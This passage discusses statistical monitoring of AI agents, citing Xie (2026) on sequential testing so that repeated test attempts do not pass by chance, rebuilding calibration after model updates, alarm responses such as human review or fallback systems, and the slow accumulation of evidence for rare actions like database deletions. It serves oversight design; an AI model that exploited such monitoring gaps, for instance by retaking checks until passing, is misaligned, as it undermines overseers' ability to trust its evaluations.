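An agent that can retake a test until it passes will eventually pass by luck, so repeated attempts need a test that stays valid when results are checked repeatedly. Earlier results may also no longer apply after an update. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends that when monitoring detects a lasting change, organisations consider suspending old calibration guarantees and rebuilding them from new data. Possible responses to an alarm include human review, using a fallback system and switching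 off a single feature.

For rare actions, such a record may take too long to build. If an agent proposes ten database deletions a month, collecting 300 checks would take two and a half years, and the provider will probably have replaced the model several times by then.
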